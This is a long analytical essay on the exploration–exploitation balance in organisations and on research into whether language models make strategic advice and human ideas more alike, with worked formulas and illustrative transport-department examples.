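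How much this cost them depended on the industry. Where firms spent little on research, the balance hardly mattered, while in research-intensive industries it mattered a great deal. For an industry of average research intensity, the estimated contribution of an exploratory share $x$ to Tobin's Q is

$$0.321x - 0.221x^2,$$

which is highest at an $x$ of about 0.73. The top of the curve is nearly flat. A firm that moved from 0.5 to 0.73 would gain only about 0.01 in the first year. If it stayed there, the gain would build up to about 0.07, because in the model 84 per cent of one year's value carries over to the next. The downward bend is also only weakly significant, at the 10 per cent level.

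Counting words is a crude way to measure what a company does. Uotila and colleagues set their program to ignore "PlayStation" and "Internet Explorer", and its scores for 14 companies had a correlation of 0.52 with human judgements. Ugur, Belderbos and colleagues (2024), in *The Long March*, tested the method more severely on news about 161 manufacturers from 1996 to 2003. They had two people label 200 articles as exploration or exploitation, and kept the 152 on which both agreed. March's words gave the right label for 49 per cent of these, no better than chance. "Play" had the wrong sense in 60 per cent of the cases they checked, and "execution" in 80 per cent. With these words, the inverted U was no longer statistically significant.

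Ugur and colleagues then built a list of seven frequent words in two distinct groups. "Search", "discover" and "collaboration" stood for exploration, and "advanced", "control", "enhance" and "improve" for exploitation. They found the inverted U again, with a peak at a share of about 0.63. But the new list labelled only 91 of the 152 articles correctly, while labelling every article as exploration would have been right for 90. Errors in single articles may cancel out over a company's year of news, so the score could still be informative. But Ugur and colleagues used the expected curve as one test of whether their words were valid, so the same curve cannot also be independent evidence that March was right. The claim that most large firms explore too little therefore has some support, but not much from this kind of data.

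### Separate units or alternating periods

An organisation that has to both exploit and explore can try to keep the two from interfering with each other. Managing this is usually called *organisational ambidexterity*. Benner and Tushman (2003), in *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management*, proposed that companies apply process management in some units and keep it out of others, with senior managers responsible for connecting them. For example, a transport department could run its signals team under strict procedures while a small group, reporting to the same director, tried out night deliveries.

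Another approach is for the whole organisation to alternate, exploring for some years and exploiting for others. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that swinging between enthusiasm for efficiency and enthusiasm for innovation does not achieve a balance. Greve (2007), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Product Innovation*, a study of shipbuilding between 1972 and 2000, argued that exploring and exploiting rely on different routines and skills, so an organisation finds it easier to specialise in one than to do both efficiently. This would explain why companies might want separate units, and why a company that switches might be bad at the new activity for a while.

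Some researchers go further and deny that the two activities have to compete. March's argument assumes scarce resources, but critics reply, as Ugur and colleagues explain, that knowledge is not scarce in the way money is. An engineer who uses a method does not use it up, and may get better at learning others. The robot makers are the best evidence here for this position. Uotila and colleagues could hardly have found that the two activities are independent, because they measured exploration as a share, so a larger share for one always meant a smaller share for the other. On either view, the engineer's working hours and the budget remain scarce.

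There is less evidence that separate units are the way to get both. Katila and Ahuja did not examine how the firms that combined depth with scope were organised, and the patent study of paint and photography compared levels of certification, not firms with and without separate units. Benner and Tushman also cite company histories. Motorola, where Six Sigma began, struggled to follow its successful RAZR phone with anything as original, though it also had to compete with the iPhone. At 3M, the chief executive James McNerney introduced Six Sigma in 2001, and his successor George Buckley later complained that the company had come to value sameness more than creativity. These histories fit the theory about process management, but Benner and Tushman say that such accounts cannot support causal claims.

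### How far the comparison with language models goes

Process management and language models both produce gains that managers can measure quickly. A factory can count its defects before and after Six Sigma, and an office can time how long a memo takes with and without a model. Benner gave an example of how this can go wrong. A company that applies process management to patenting may judge the result by the number of patents, because counting them is much easier than measuring how innovative each one is. It then gets more patents, but each may be less important. An office that counted the proposals its staff wrote with a language model could make the same mistake.

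Both tools can also spread from work they suit to work they don't. Benner warned that process management in one part of a company can spread to others unless managers deliberately prevent it. A language model may spread more easily because it doesn't require a consultant to map the work or an auditor to approve it, and because the same program that tidies up a report on signal timings will also suggest what to do about traffic.

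Auditing is also a reason to expect a weaker effect from generative AI than from ISO 9000. ISO 9000 is meant to make people do the same thing each time, and auditors check that a certified company follows its documented process. Staff can usually ignore a model's suggestion or ask it for ten others. If a model narrows what an office considers, it is because people accept its answers without being required to.

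ISO 9000 and language models differ most in where the standard comes from. ISO 9000 requires a company to document its own processes, so two certified firms can work in different ways. Certification makes each firm more consistent with its own past, and the photography patents narrowed towards knowledge the firm had already used. A language model also draws on what other organisations have written, so a photographic film manufacturer with such a model in 1995 could have asked it how digital sensors work.

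Benner and Tushman anticipated part of this in their 2015 article. They argued that cheap computing, search and communication were moving innovation out of individual firms and into open communities, and that this might undermine basic assumptions of their field, including that firms search close to what they know. If that assumption fails, the patent study is a poor guide to how far a firm with a language model will search beyond what it already knows.

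Benner and Tushman's measure would also be poor at detecting the harm a model might do. If ten makers of photographic film followed the same model's advice and all patented the same kind of sensor, which none of them had worked on before, the measure would count all ten as exploring.

Katila and Ahuja discussed a version of this problem, in which a firm that searches widely ends up exactly replicating an existing product. They expected firms to avoid this by combining outside knowledge with their own deep understanding, which competitors lack. That may be one reason depth and scope worked better together. If a firm gets its outside knowledge from the same model as everyone else, what its own engineers know would matter even more.

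## Strategic advice from language models

Managers already ask language models what their companies should do. Researchers can ask many models the same question, hundreds of times each, and check whether the answers cluster, before any organisation has acted on them.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made models take sides on seven tensions in business strategy. One was whether a company should differentiate its products or treat them as standard goods (commoditisation). Another was whether it should use technology to automate jobs or to help the people who do them (augmentation). Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and offered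 the models two solutions each time.

The models mostly recommended differentiation over commoditisation, augmentation over automation, and the long term over the short term, whatever company the question described. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made no difference. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues warn against this because a hybrid strategy can lack focus.

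They call this preference for fashionable ideas over reasoned ones *trendslop*. Levina's own summary of the article compares a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" who repeats what is popular. They suggest that models pick up the associations words have in their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" outdated. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper on strategy, similarly attributes both the good and the bad performance of language models to their sensitivity to how often things occur in that text.

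### What a forced choice can show

Asking a model to choose between two options that a researcher has written doesn't test how it searches for options. If an official asks whether to automate the traffic signals or give the engineers better tools, the answer shows which of the two the model prefers. Only an open question, such as how to cut traffic in the centre, shows whether the model would suggest something else, such as night deliveries. Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to expand the list of options and leaving the decision to people.

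Giving models only two options can also hide how strong a shared preference is. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models answer questions about cultural conflict by choosing among nine responses, each reflecting the values of a different part of the world. Every model chose the Nordic response most often, but its average share was 20.2 per cent, against 11 per cent by chance. The strongest preference, that of Claude 4 Sonnet, was 30.6 per cent. These questions were not about strategy, so the figures cannot correct the trendslop result, but they are a reason to test strategic advice with more than two options.

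Uniform advice is bad for a company only when the facts of its situation favour the other option. A company that will run out of cash in three months, for example, should probably focus on the short term, and recommending a ten-year plan would ignore its situation. When the arguments are balanced, giving every company the same advice may do each one little harm, but it still makes companies more alike.

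Levinthal and March thought that organisations neglect the distant future, but the models recommended paying attention to it. A company that took the models' advice might therefore explore more than it would have on its own, while following the same fashion as its competitors.

### Original answers that resemble one another

Open-ended questions are a better test of search. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), Wenger and Kenett compared language models with people on three standard creativity tests, with details in their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). In the Alternative Uses Test, 22 models and 102 people listed creative uses for objects such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last. In the Divergent Association Task, they listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

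Wenger and Kenett scored an answer's originality by its distance from the starting point or, in the last test, by the distance between its words. They then measured the embedding distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
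| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual answers from models were about as original as individual answers from people, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Wenger and Kenett measured this similarity using only seven models, one from each developer, so that closely related models would not exaggerate it. In a separate test, five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another by 0.441 on average, and unrelated models by 0.445. A manager who got a second opinion from another company's model would have gained hardly any variety.

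Part of the gap between people and models came from the form of the answers, since it fell from 0.28 to 0.14 when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses. Their comparison group was a hundred strangers recruited online, who probably think less alike than a dozen engineers who have worked on the same junctions for years. The result is therefore better evidence of what a whole society might lose than of what one department would.

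The pattern extends to practical problems. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that specific briefs and prompting strategies made individual solutions more novel, but solutions from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. A city that asked several models for ways to reduce traffic might therefore get many proposals for apps and sensors.

### Similar in meaning, different in detail

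The seven models in the creativity tests date from around the time of GPT-4o, and later ones may differ. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Test, the embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the oldest to below 0.40 among the newest. On 100 open-ended questions from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

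Embedding distance may be a poor guide here, however. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured the answers of 18 models in 25 ways, which they grouped into meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers to the same question from one model ($D_{intra}$), between answers to the same question from different models ($D_{inter}$), and between answers picked at random from all questions and models ($D_{random}$). They combined these into a score:

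$$N = \frac{D_{random} - D_{inter}}{D_{random} - D_{intra}}.$$

An $N$ of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and an $N$ of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers do. The average embedding distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 between random answers, so $N$ was 0.905, the highest of all 25 measures. $N$ was 0.341 for a measure of shared wording and 0.115 for the way an answer opens. Different models gave answers with similar meanings in different words.

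Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10 per cent, in line with the trend that Patel and colleagues found, but distance rose by 9.6 per cent on a measure that compares answers sentence by sentence. When Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, the sentence measure correlated more strongly with their ratings (0.606) than embedding similarity did (0.417). Two models might, for example, both recommend managing the demand for road space but disagree about whether to use parking fees or a congestion charge. Averages over whole answers could miss that disagreement, which a council needs to know about.

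Each model became more repetitive. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, while the distance between different models' answers rose on 14 of 21. An office that always asks the same model would see less variety over time, and one that asks several might see slightly more. But much of the growing difference between models is in style. The largest increase that Qiu and colleagues highlight, 169 per cent, was in how answers end.

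Jiang and colleagues claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", based partly on how many pairs of answers had an embedding similarity above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applied the same threshold to answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also passed. The pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so some of the convergence was real.

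They also counted the ideas directly by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and having another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. The labels included 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. The models could produce the rarer ideas, but when they gave only one metaphor, they usually compared time to a river.

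### Choosing again and again

An organisation often asks for advice, tries something, and asks again after seeing the result. Psychologists study such situations with *bandit tasks*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of a reward and sees only the result of the option chosen. The player has to balance exploitation against exploration.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave this task to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. In each of 100 rounds, the model chose to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. When both planets paid out 25 per cent of the time, people split their choices about evenly. The models almost always started with X, and at the least random setting they chose the same planet in at least 80 of the 100 rounds in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. After a round without gold, DeepSeek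 and Gemini changed planets only 3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 9 per cent.

This rigid behaviour barely reduced the models' rewards. When the planets were equal, the choice between them didn't matter. In the other version, X gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent, so the planet that the models tried first was also the better one. At their less random settings they earned 73 to 74 rewards, while a player who always chose X could expect 75. A competency trap requires the untried option to be better.

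Wang and colleagues explained the rigidity with a learning formula. After each round, the player's estimate $V$ of the chosen planet moves towards the result $r$ (1 for gold, 0 for nothing) at a learning rate $A$, and the probability of choosing Y depends on the difference between the estimates:

$$V \leftarrow V + A(r - V), \qquad P(Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau (V_Y - V_X)}}.$$

A high $\tau$ makes the player almost always choose the planet with the higher estimate. For the equal planets, the fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and $\tau$ was almost 5, the upper limit the researchers allowed. They concluded that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

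However, the formula does not reproduce how rigid the models were. If a model has settled on X when both planets pay out 25 per cent of the time, its estimate is about 0.25 for X and 0 for the untried Y. With a $\tau$ of 5, it would choose X 78 per cent of the time and visit Y in about one round in five, much more often than the models did. The models may have been repeating their previous answer, and Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions of the formula should include this possibility. A model that repeats itself would stay whatever the results were, unlike people in a competency trap, who stay because the old routine gives good results.

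Adding randomness did not fix this. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched far more often but chose the better planet only 65 per cent of the time, and its rewards fell to 50. Many current models reason in writing before choosing, but Wang and colleagues limited every answer to a single token, which prevented this.

Other tasks give different results. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) had models decide how much stock to order before they knew the demand. The models adjusted their orders toward recent demand more than people do, which is nearly the opposite of rigidity. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploring and exploiting separately. The models were worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting past results, but they helped with exploring when there were many options with meaningful descriptions,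 because they could suggest good candidates to try. Suggesting candidates is closer to what a transport department wants from a model than choosing between two planets.

### Money already spent

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, which researchers call *escalation of commitment*. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this with a version of an earlier experiment on people. The model invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, received that division's results for the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. On average, it gave the division it had first chosen $4.65 million if the results were bad and $14.41 million if they were good. People in the original experiment had been most likely to escalate when they were responsible for a bad choice, so in this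 test the model escalated less than people had.

As an adviser, the model supported a vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division in none of 500 trials. It supported only 12.6 per cent of plans to move money out of a failing division, but 85.8 per cent of plans to move it out of a successful one. Weighing costs and benefits is unlikely to produce this combination.

Personal stakes changed the result. Barkett and colleagues told the model to play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. The researchers interpret this as attachment to an identity, but the stock options also gave the character a financial reason to support the division. They also report that two models deliberating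 as equals almost always escalated, but this result is hard to rely on because the averages are inconsistent. One division's average share is 46 per cent in one group and 99 per cent in the other. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about midway between those figures, but it is given as 49 per cent.

If framing matters this much, an official who tells a model about the department's twenty years of work on traffic signals might get different advice from one who only describes the traffic. The experiment used one model from April 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested several model families across versions and sizes, and reports that larger and more advanced models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs but more human-like answers on tasks about preferences. Deciding whether to abandon an investment involves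 both beliefs and preferences.

### Simulated companies with a known future

In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models play technology companies from 1990 to 2040. In each period, departments wrote memos, a critic attacked them, and a board decided what to build. For the periods up to 2020, a judge scored the decisions against what really happened. In all 24 of these decisions, across four simulated companies, the judge gave a higher score for recognising the coming technology than for choosing where to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In a 1996 memo, a department at one company proposed ranking web pages by what people clicked on. The board instead built an exchange for business documents, which was closer to the company's existing business, and dropped the ranking research two years later.

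This resembles the way real firms search close to what they know. But the models were trained on texts written after 1996 that showed which companies had won, a problem that Ghosh calls *hindsight leakage*. This would mainly raise the marks for recognising the coming technology, so it could produce part of the gap by itself. The same model also played both the company and the judge, and the later runs probably had access to records of the first. In every run, scores rose over time while the judge's marks for avoiding hindsight fell, so the apparent learning could also come from hindsight.

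### Are human consultants any more varied?

The charge of trendslop applies an old complaint about consultants to language models. Rogelberg's article cites *The Big Con*, in which the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consultants sell governments and companies an impression of value and little else. Their criticism concerns whether the advice is useful, not how varied it is, and useless reports can still recommend different things.

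The comparisons with people described above also don't show whether consultants' advice would vary more than the models'. Wenger and Kenett recruited members of the public, and the human players in the bandit task were not giving advice. A direct test would give several consultancies the same companies and the same seven tensions, with an open request for options, and compare the spread of their answers with that of the models. Consultants might also give similar answers, because they can sell one client what worked for another. If their answers are as similar as the models', a city that replaces them with a model loses little variety and saves the fee. Many cities cannot afford consultants, and for them the relevant comparison is with the list their own staff would have written.

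## Pools of ideas from people assisted by a model

Staff who use a model can reject its suggestions, combine them or add their own, so their ideas might stay varied even when the model's answers are similar. Researchers test this by giving many people the same creative task, letting some of them use a model, and comparing how much the ideas differ within each group.

### A toy made from a brick and a fan

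The most striking result comes from a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School. They reanalysed ideas that Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung had collected in five experiments on whether ChatGPT makes people more creative. Participants worked on everyday problems, such as finding a gift or a new use for household items. According to Rice Magazine's *ChatGPT's Creative Side*, Lee and Chung compared ChatGPT users with people who searched the web, people who had no tool, or both, depending on the experiment.

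Lee and Chung looked at the quality of individual ideas. According to the University of Houston's *New UH/Rice Study Says ChatGPT Could Help People with Creativity*, ordinary people and experts with more than five years of business experience both rated the ChatGPT group's ideas as more creative, without knowing which group an idea came from. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same advantages, which ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. They also checked whether people who spent longer on the task improved on ChatGPT's output. In the experiment they examined, time and creativity were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.079), so the raters seem to have been judging mostly the model's work.

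Meincke and colleagues compared the ideas with one another instead. In one experiment, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. An idea counted as unique if no other idea in the set shared its concept. Knowledge at Wharton reports that only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, against 100 per cent of the ideas from people working without it. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". According to Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so outside help does not always narrow a pool. Unlike ChatGPT, which gives one answer, a search engine returns pages by many authors.

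Meincke and colleagues measured similarity across all five experiments with a Google tool that scores how close two texts are in meaning. The ChatGPT group's ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, and other measures of similarity gave similar results. With only five experiments, many of these comparisons must reuse the same ideas, so the 37 are much weaker evidence than 37 separate confirmations would be. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, and Meincke and colleagues suspected that its task left little room for variety.

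They also noticed that participants had often typed similar prompts, so part of the convergence came from the users. That part may be easy to fix by varying the prompts or the models.

Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5. Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's. Both models are several generations old, but newer ones may not produce more varied ideas, since Patel and colleagues found that models' answers to the Alternative Uses Test had become more alike up to 2026.

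The figure of 100 per cent would probably be lower among colleagues or in a larger pool. The participants, like those in Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, were strangers, whose ideas probably overlap less than those of colleagues. In a larger pool, each idea has more chances of matching another.

### Better stories that resemble one another

A year earlier, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) had reported a milder version of the same pattern in fiction. In the study, 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Almost nine in ten of those who could ask for ideas did. They could read the ideas but not paste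 them into their stories.

Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered ideas. Access to one idea raised a story's novelty by 5.4 per cent on average, and access to five raised it by 8.1 per cent. Usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a published book, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 per cent. The writers' ratings of their own stories showed no such difference.

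The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale up to 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, each about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories. Assisted stories were about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's ideas than unassisted ones, which suggests that writers stayed near the idea they had read.

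The rise in similarity among Doshi and Hauser's stories, a tenth of the range, is much less convergence than nine identical castles. Doshi and Hauser assigned the topics at random, and everyone with the same topic got ideas from the same fixed prompt, which should have made the stories more alike. But the writers still had to write eight sentences of their own, while Lee and Chung's participants could submit what ChatGPT had given them.

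The benefit went mostly to weaker writers. Before writing, everyone took the Divergent Association Task, the ten-word test that Wenger and Kenett also used. Among low scorers, access to five ideas from the model raised novelty by 10.7 per cent and usefulness by 11.5 per cent, bringing their stories level with those of high scorers. High scorers gained almost nothing, and Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that the model made the best stories better than what very creative people write alone. For an institution that will use only one idea from the pool, the effect on the best ideas matters more than the average effect.

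Any outside suggestion, from a model or not, might make people's ideas more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) tested this in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* by comparing ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists who are stuck. Each person's list of ideas was about equally varied with either aid. Ideas from different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT, which a user could not have seen from a single list.

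### How variety changes as more people use a model

If handing in the model's answer explains most of the loss, then the way people divide the work with a model should make a large difference. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested this with a newer model, Qwen3-235B. They used four tasks that asked for a scientific hypothesis and four that asked for a very short story, and collected 50 answers to each task in each of four settings:

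- People worked alone.
- The model did everything, as if people had copied its answer.
- The model wrote a draft and a person finished it.
- A person wrote a draft and the model finished it.

One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. In the examples Nguyen and colleagues print, people suggested a huge cloud, aliens feeding on the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The model's three answers all involved dark matter drifting across space.

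Copying raised human-rated quality the most and saved the most time, but it also reduced variety the most. The two shared settings kept more variety than copying, but less than people had on their own. People who wrote the first draft themselves produced better answers than people who finished the model's draft, but took about as long as people without a model. People short of time therefore have a reason to let the model write the first draft. Doshi and Hauser compared the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves everyone with less variety.

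Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety depends on the share $x$ of people who use the model. Choose two answers at random from the pool. Both come from unaided people with probability $(1-x)^2$, both from users of the model with probability $x^2$, and one from each with probability $2x(1-x)$. If $D_H$ is the average difference between two unaided answers, $D_A$ between two aided ones, and $D_{HA}$ between one of each, the diversity of the pool is

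$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA}.$$

Because of the last term, diversity can rise modestly at first as more people use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D_H$ is 0.6, $D_A$ is 0.3 and $D_{HA}$ is 0.7. When a fifth of the staff use the model, diversity rises from 0.60 to 0.62, because they bring in a kind of answer their colleagues had not thought of. At two fifths it is back to 0.60, and when everyone uses the model it is 0.30. A city that tried a model in one team could see its proposals become more varied and wrongly expect the same result if every team used it.

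In the experiment, diversity generally fell as use increased, so any early rise was small. But the participants were strangers with varied ideas. In a department whose staff already think alike, $D_H$ is low and $D_{HA}$ may be much higher, so the early rise could be larger and last longer.

### The pooled evidence

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. Ideas from people who used AI were more alike, and the difference was statistically significant. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, did not explain the difference. The average effect in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), is 0.334 standard deviations, which de Rooij and Biskjaer call small. If the similarity scores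 follow a bell curve, a random score from the group using AI would be higher than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). It was weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most of an institution's questions are defined problems, so the overall average may understate the effect in institutions.

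De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at studies that gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and found that their ideas stayed more alike. If this holds up, an office could not restore the variety of its ideas just by switching the model off for one round of proposals. But the finding depends on only a few studies, and they call it preliminary.

The same caution applies to their evidence from outside the laboratory, which compares essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common and shows a small loss of variety. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied a much larger set of real texts, the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. They proposed that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. If so, a manager who skims fifty differently worded memos could overestimate how many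 different proposals they contain.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations compared with 0.33. It also found that assistance increased creativity by 0.27 standard deviations. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and the difference between the two diversity estimates shows how much they depend on which studies are included. Both analyses found a loss.

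We can't infer much about a particular office from either average, because participants in most of these experiments were members of the public working alone on ideas they would never have to carry out. Professional product teams know their materials and customers, and have colleagues who object to their ideas.

### When AI ideas made a pool more varied

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment whose result on diversity is in the opposite direction to Holzner and colleagues' estimate. Holzner and colleagues included the experiment in their comparison of people's and models' creativity but not in their estimate of diversity. The experiment had 844 volunteers, recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals, Reddit and Facebook. Each volunteer saw example uses for a tyre, a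 shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers, ranked them by creativity, and then suggested one of their own.

The examples came from earlier participants, so ideas passed down a chain of twenty people. In the control group, each person saw the last six ideas from the chain. In the other groups, ideas from GPT-3.5 replaced a few or many of these, and were either labeled as AI-generated or left unlabeled.

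When many of the examples people saw were AI ideas, their own ideas became more diverse as a group. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference from the control group, the effect was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not. With few AI ideas, the effect was 0.11 without labels, and there was no significant gain with labels. Individual ideas were no more creative in any group than in the control group. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that AI made ideas "different, not better", the reverse of what Doshi and Hauser found.

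Much of the difference comes from the control group, where unaided people copied one another. Their ideas became more alike as the chains went on, with average distance falling by 0.39 points per step on a scale of 100. In the groups that saw many AI ideas, which interrupted the copying, the slope was 0.53 or 0.57 points higher, so the distance rose slightly.

The two kinds of experiment use different comparison groups. Meincke and colleagues compared ChatGPT users with people who had never seen one another's ideas, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw only other participants' ideas. A transport department whose staff have discussed traffic together for twenty years is more like the second comparison group, because its staff already know one another's ideas. Members of the public who answer a consultation at home are more like the first, so there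 is more variety for a shared model to reduce.

Ashkinaze and colleagues stress that their participants only read AI ideas, which came from a prompt someone else had written. People who ask a model for an answer and then edit it may stick to it more closely. Participants also copied labelled AI ideas more when it was harder to think of uses for the object, though the researchers call this speculative because they tested only five objects. If this is true, offices would copy a model most on the questions where they have the fewest ideas of their own.

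In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that diversity would first fall and then recover as people combined ideas from different fields. A model rewrites each field's knowledge in the same plain style, which makes work within a field more uniform but also easier for outsiders to use. In one of Ghafouri's examples, Alzheimer's researchers notice that a compound suggested by AI shares a chemical group with an AI-suggested cancer drug, and combine the two lines of work.

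This theory has no experimental support. Ghafouri expects the recovery only where people treat a model's output as raw material to choose from. The experiments above were unlikely to detect it because most lasted a single session. But the prediction is also hard to refute, because a continuing fall in diversity could always mean that the turning point has not arrived. The theory also requires fields to stay different enough to learn from one another. A road engineer may learn something from a hospital's method of scheduling patients, but not if both offices already use the same method from the same model.

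### The best idea in the pool

A city that collects fifty proposals will build one or two of them, so it needs its best proposal to be very good. Assistance from a model raises the average quality, which helps, but it also makes proposals more alike, so fewer of them are separate attempts.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with a given mean and standard deviation (sd), and that the qualities of any two ideas in the pool have a correlation of $\rho$. Each idea's quality then has a part that it shares with the whole pool and a part of its own. Collecting more ideas cannot improve the shared part, because it is the same for all of them. Only the part of its own, whose standard deviation is $\text{sd}\sqrt{1-\rho}$, gives the city anything to choose between. The expected quality of the best of $N$ ideas is therefore

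$$\text{mean} + \text{sd}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c(N),$$

where $c(N)$ is the average highest value among $N$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for a single idea, 1.16 for five and 2.51 for a hundred.

In an invented example, unaided and aided ideas both have a standard deviation of 1. Unaided ideas have a mean of 0 and are independent, while aided ideas have a mean of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6.

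| Ideas in the pool | Expected best, unaided | Expected best, aided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 1.035 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.236 |
| 7 | 1.352 | 1.355 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 1.400 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 1.681 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 2.086 |

When each pool has seven or fewer ideas, the best idea comes from the people who used the model, but with eight or more it comes from those who didn't. A manager who asks three people for a proposal should therefore let them use the model, but in an open competition with a hundred entries, it is better if the entrants don't.

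The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions. With the gain of 0.27 that Holzner and colleagues found, and the same correlation, unaided ideas would be ahead in pools of three or more. With the largest advantage in Lee and Chung's experiments, 1.88, aided ideas would be ahead in a pool of any realistic size. If the gain stayed at 0.5 but the correlation were only 0.2, the unaided pool would need hundreds of thousands of ideas to catch up. The experiments don't determine $\rho$, because they measured how similar ideas are in meaning, not whether they succeed or fail together.

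The example also assumes that assistance improves good and bad ideas equally. Doshi and Hauser found that it mostly helped the weaker writers, which would narrow the spread of quality. If the aided ideas had a standard deviation of 0.8, the unaided pool would do better with as few as four ideas.

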